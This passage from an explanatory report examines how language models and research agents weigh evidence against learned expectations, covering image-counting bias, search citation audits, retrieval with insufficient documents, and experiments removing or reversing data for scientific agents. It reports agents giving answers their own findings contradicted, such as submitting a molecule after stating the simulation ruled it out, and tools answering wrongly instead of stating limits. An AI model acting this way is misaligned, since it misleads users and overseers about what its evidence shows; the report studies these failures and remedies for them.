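For pictures, training in the specific skill seems to help. Models trained to count, including the small Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02% on the altered pictures, about twice the average of the leading commercial systems, and gave the familiar answer less than half as often. In the two families of open models that Vo and colleagues compared, the larger versions tended to do worse than the smaller ones and had bias rates about 1.26 times as high. A larger model has more capacity to learn that chickens have two legs, and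 nothing in ordinary pretraining teaches it when to disregard that knowledge.

### How far "cannot separate" is right

Bayes' rule requires a reasoner to combine prior expectations and evidence into a single probability. An ideal reasoner who ended up 23% sure of three stripes would have mixed the two as thoroughly as the model does. The strong form of the charge that AI systems confuse statistical assumptions with evidence relies on the fact that both reach the output as a single set of probabilities, but the mistake lies in giving them the wrong weights.

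The experiments show that models can give learned expectations and evidence in the prompt the right weight. Claude Opus followed nine in ten correct documents and kept its own answer against most false ones, which it could not have done by always trusting one side. GPT-5 declined to answer most questions about missing charts. A system that could not distinguish an expectation from an observation would have no basis for either behavior, so the strong form of the claim is not true of every language model.

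The charge is well supported as a claim about reliability. Models accepted false sentences about drug doses, and a year later related models failed to detect a chicken's third leg in an image. Whether a model followed the evidence depended on how familiar the subject was, how plausible the evidence looked, whether the answer was stated or had to be worked out, and sometimes on a formatting instruction. OpenAI's results with missing charts went from very bad to good and back within a few releases, so users can't assume that a newer model has solved the problem.

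A reader can't tell from a reply of "three stripes" whether the model counted the stripes or remembered the number, and the experiments on introspection give little reason to trust the model's own account. A better test is to ask the same question in separate chats, with and without the document or picture. If the answer changes, the evidence had some influence. If it stays the same, the evidence may have confirmed what the model expected or may have had no effect, and a user can't tell which from one question.

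Asadi and colleagues propose comparing the whole range of a model's answers to many questions with and without images. If the answers hardly change, the model can't be relying on the images. A hospital could run this test before buying a program that reads X-rays. It could also include cases in which the written history suggests one diagnosis and the X-ray clearly shows another. The two sources usually agree, so only a conflict reveals which one the program follows.

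## How systems use evidence they search for or gather themselves

In the experiments on prompts, researchers chose the document or picture and gave it to the model. Most chatbots can now search the web for evidence themselves, and agents can run programs, simulations and laboratory instruments over many steps. These systems have more evidence to work with, but there are also more points at which a learned expectation can displace it.

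### From a query to a citation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers using documents found by a search. Suppose a tenant in Scotland asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give. The model first determines whether to search, and it may skip the search if it has high confidence in a wrong figure. If it does search, it writes a query, and a search engine returns a list of pages. Software selects the passages that best match the question and adds them to the context window. The model then writes an answer and attaches links.

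Each step can fail. The query may leave out "Scotland" and bring back pages about English law. The search engine may return a page that predates a change in the rules, or a passage that resembles the question without answering it. Even with the right passage in the prompt, the model may give a figure it learned in training. It may also link to a page that covers the right subject but doesn't contain the claim. In every case, the tenant sees a fluent answer with a link. The journalists in the EBU and BBC audit could see the bad links but not which step had produced them.

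For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original article among its first three results. Across 1,600 queries, the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

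ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles. It expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Every tool except Copilot was more likely to give a wrong answer than to state a limitation, and Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Some publishers had blocked the tools' software from reading their sites, which explains why a tool might fail to find an article but not why it would name a different one. People rarely ask a chatbot to trace a quotation, so the 60% figure does not measure the error rate for ordinary searches.

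### When the documents don't contain the answer

A wrong answer after a search may mean that the documents were inadequate or that the model misused good ones. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these cases by using a language model to judge whether each set of documents was sufficient, meaning that it contained enough information to answer the question.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well when the documents were sufficient, but when they were not, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Insufficient documents could be worse than none. Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Having documents seems to have made the model much more likely to answer. NewsGuard gave a similar explanation for the disappearance of refusals from its own tests.

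The researchers also combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's own confidence to decide when the system should decline to answer. Among the questions the system did answer, the share it got right rose by 2% to 10%. The gain is modest partly because a model can still answer correctly from insufficient documents by combining a partial clue in the text with something it already knows.

How much search reduces error depends on the question. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly on its own, while a version built for search answered 90% correctly. But SimpleQA is an ideal case for search because each question has one short, published answer. The assistants in the EBU and BBC audit could all search too, and 20% of their answers still had significant accuracy problems.

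Accuracy also depends on which model reads the search results. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-5's replies were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error when both models had search enabled. OpenAI measured this itself, on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use.

### Agents that run their own tests

An agent doing research may have no published answer to find. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required more investigation, such as identifying unknown metal ions by adding reagents to a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

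The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The best agents scored near the maximum on guided procedural tasks, but no agent reached 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and spectra tasks.

To study how the agents reached their answers, the researchers used a sample of 626 traces, which record an agent's working text, actions and results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, coded the traces. It first labeled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, and supported each label with a quotation. It then linked related steps, such as a test to its result and the result to a judgment based on it. Software searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. A result that led to no later step counted as ignored evidence, and a hypothesis that led to no test counted as an untested claim.

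| Share of traces with the pattern | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Belief revised after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No belief revised at any point | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |

The 68% in the first row is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one result unused, so it does not mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. The coding rules also treated every tool output as evidence, even routine output, which may be why the rate was highest (82%) on procedural tasks. Claude was the most successful of the three models and ran the most tools, so it had more chances to leave a result unused.

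The 26% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of all the coded traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. The agent left a contradiction unresolved in 23% of Claude's traces and 24% of GPT-4o's, which is a more direct sign of trouble.

In one of these traces, Claude had to identify a molecule from data that included its NMR spectrum, in which hydrogen atoms produce characteristic signals. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum that this molecule would give. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from only three. This was a good test, and Claude read the result correctly, writing, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It still submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

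The coding was only moderately well checked. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels. But they saw each label before judging it, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would have chosen the same labels themselves. The paper's appendix also gives different percentages in its text and its table, including 88% and 81% for how often Claude ignored evidence. The patterns are probably real, but the exact rates are uncertain.

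### Taking the evidence away

A trace may not show what produced an answer, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 demonstrated. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) instead changed the evidence and checked whether the answer changed too. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a test in which agents analyze gene activity in individual cells, and made three altered copies of each question's data.

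The first copy was a control, with the cells and genes in a different order and new identifiers for cells and donors. In the second, the researchers removed the evidence for the right answer, for example by deleting the relevant gene. In the third, they reversed the evidence so that the data supported a different option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to check that each edit had worked, and it had in every case. The agents ran three times per model on every copy, in a fresh workspace without web access. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex.

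| Model | Score with original data | Score with no data at all | Score after evidence removed | Followed reversed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% |

The three Claude models still averaged 77% of the available points on the benchmark after the researchers removed the evidence. Most of those points did not depend on the data, since the same models averaged 83% when they received only the question and some background. The control edits changed answers no more often than repeating a run did.

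The Claude agents often detected that something was missing. Their average stated confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100, and in 35% of the runs they reported that the data could not settle the question. But in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. One question about a study of the human hamstring tendon asked which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells" (the cells that line blood vessels). Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the gene PECAM1 was not in the data, then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left".

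That is a fairly reasonable way to answer a multiple-choice question, since the other options were well-known markers of other kinds of cells and the agent had no way to choose "none of these can be determined". When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with evidence removed and never when the data were intact. Their score without the evidence fell from 77% to 31%. Much of the problem therefore came from the answer format, which rewarded guessing just as ordinary right-or-wrong scoring does.

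The reversed data are harder to explain this way, because they did support one of the options. The Claude agents followed them in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Some of this caution is defensible. Claude Sonnet 5 found the gene RHO most active in the eye's cone cells, although biologists know it as a rod-cell gene. It concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods". By Bayes' rule, one odd file may not be enough to overturn a well-established fact. The hamstring question could also be read as asking what the original researchers did, and changing the data would not change that answer.

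But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells (67%). If they had been weighing the evidence against established biology, they should have accepted these reversals much more often.

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The data still supported the same answers, but the agents could no longer rely on what they had learned about each gene. The Claude agents' score without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance for four options, while their score with the original data barely changed, from 94% to 91%. They also followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%.

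This is some of the best evidence for the weak form of the second charge, because the researchers changed the prior and kept the measurements the same. The agents could analyze the data well enough to find the new answer, but familiar names often kept them from using it. Codes also remove other clues to meaning, so competition from the prior may not fully explain the result. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 18 questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for following reversed evidence is 39% to 80%.

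Zhang and Li credited a right answer only if the agent also followed the evidence when it was reversed, and changed its answer or reported a problem when the evidence disappeared. This lowered the Claude agents' average from 95% to 41%. Haiku, the least accurate of the five models, scored highest at 56%, partly because it often changed its answer after the evidence disappeared without reporting that anything was missing. When the measure required such a report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

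### Making the system record what it believes

One remedy for agents that notice contradictions but ignore them is software that makes them record their hypotheses and what would change them. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces such a system, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and a written reason, and it can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported only if the probability is at least 80%, and refuted only if it is at most 20%. The software keeps every entry, so a researcher can later see which result changed the agent's estimate.

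The researchers tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation program favors and why. In one run, GPT-5.5 registered 16 hypotheses and settled or set aside all of them. An agent with the same model and an ordinary planning system spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief. This comparison, with three runs each, somewhat favors the protocol because its software automatically counts a belief update whenever new evidence changes a probability. The planning agent may have updated its beliefs without saying so. The researchers did not test whether the protocol produced more accurate conclusions.

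The protocol also relies on the model to weigh the evidence, update the probability, and certify that its own results are sound. No hypothesis that began with a probability above 70% was refuted. The agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or it may have tested the ones it rated highly too leniently. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having independent programs or a second agent check the evidence.

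*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the beliefs more precise by representing them as several competing causal models, each a set of equations stating which quantities affect which others. The system chooses an experiment on which the models disagree and records each model's prediction before running it. When a prediction fails, the system revises the equations and rejects any revision that contradicts earlier results. An agent that has to keep its beliefs consistent with failed predictions can't easily call an isopropyl ester disproved and then submit it anyway.

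Zhao and colleagues tested EvoSCM in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. GPT-5.5 succeeded on the first attempt 56.4% of the time with EvoSCM and 7.3% without it, and EvoSCM made its average prediction error about 100 times smaller. When the researchers replaced EvoSCM's equations with hypotheses in ordinary prose, the score for explaining the laws fell from 75.1% to 48.2%, slightly below that of the original agent. To help, the written beliefs had to be in a form that yielded definite predictions.

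Choosing experiments at random lowered the score about as much, to 47.5%. All of these results come from simulations, where a prediction is clearly right or wrong and experiments are easy to run. Laboratory measurements are noisier, and an agent could more easily attribute a failed prediction to the equipment.

### Whether the fault lies in the model or the software

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute agents' failures to the underlying model. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools, accounted for 1.5%. They also started some agents partway through a successful run. On the ion and spectra tasks, one or two good opening steps did not help, and agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

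But the study compared only two simple scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the agent wrote its actions. Neither made the agent predict a result or revise a hypothesis, so the 1.5% doesn't measure how much a better scaffold would help. Results with EvoSCM suggest that a better scaffold could help a great deal. With EvoSCM, GPT-5.4 scored 65.3% for explaining the physical laws, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 51.6% without it.

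Software can't entirely make up for a weak model. The open model Qwen3.6 scored 48.9% with causal models it developed itself, but 74.0% with those developed by GPT-5.6-Sol. Under the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, GPT-5.5 registered an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, while the older GPT-4.1 registered only four. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

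Zhang and Li's use of coded gene names had a large effect on whether agents followed the data, even though the model and its scaffold stayed the same. A laboratory could hide familiar names in the same way before giving an agent its measurements. The agent would then be less likely to repeat its prior expectations, but it would also be unable to use background knowledge that might help it detect a mislabeled column.
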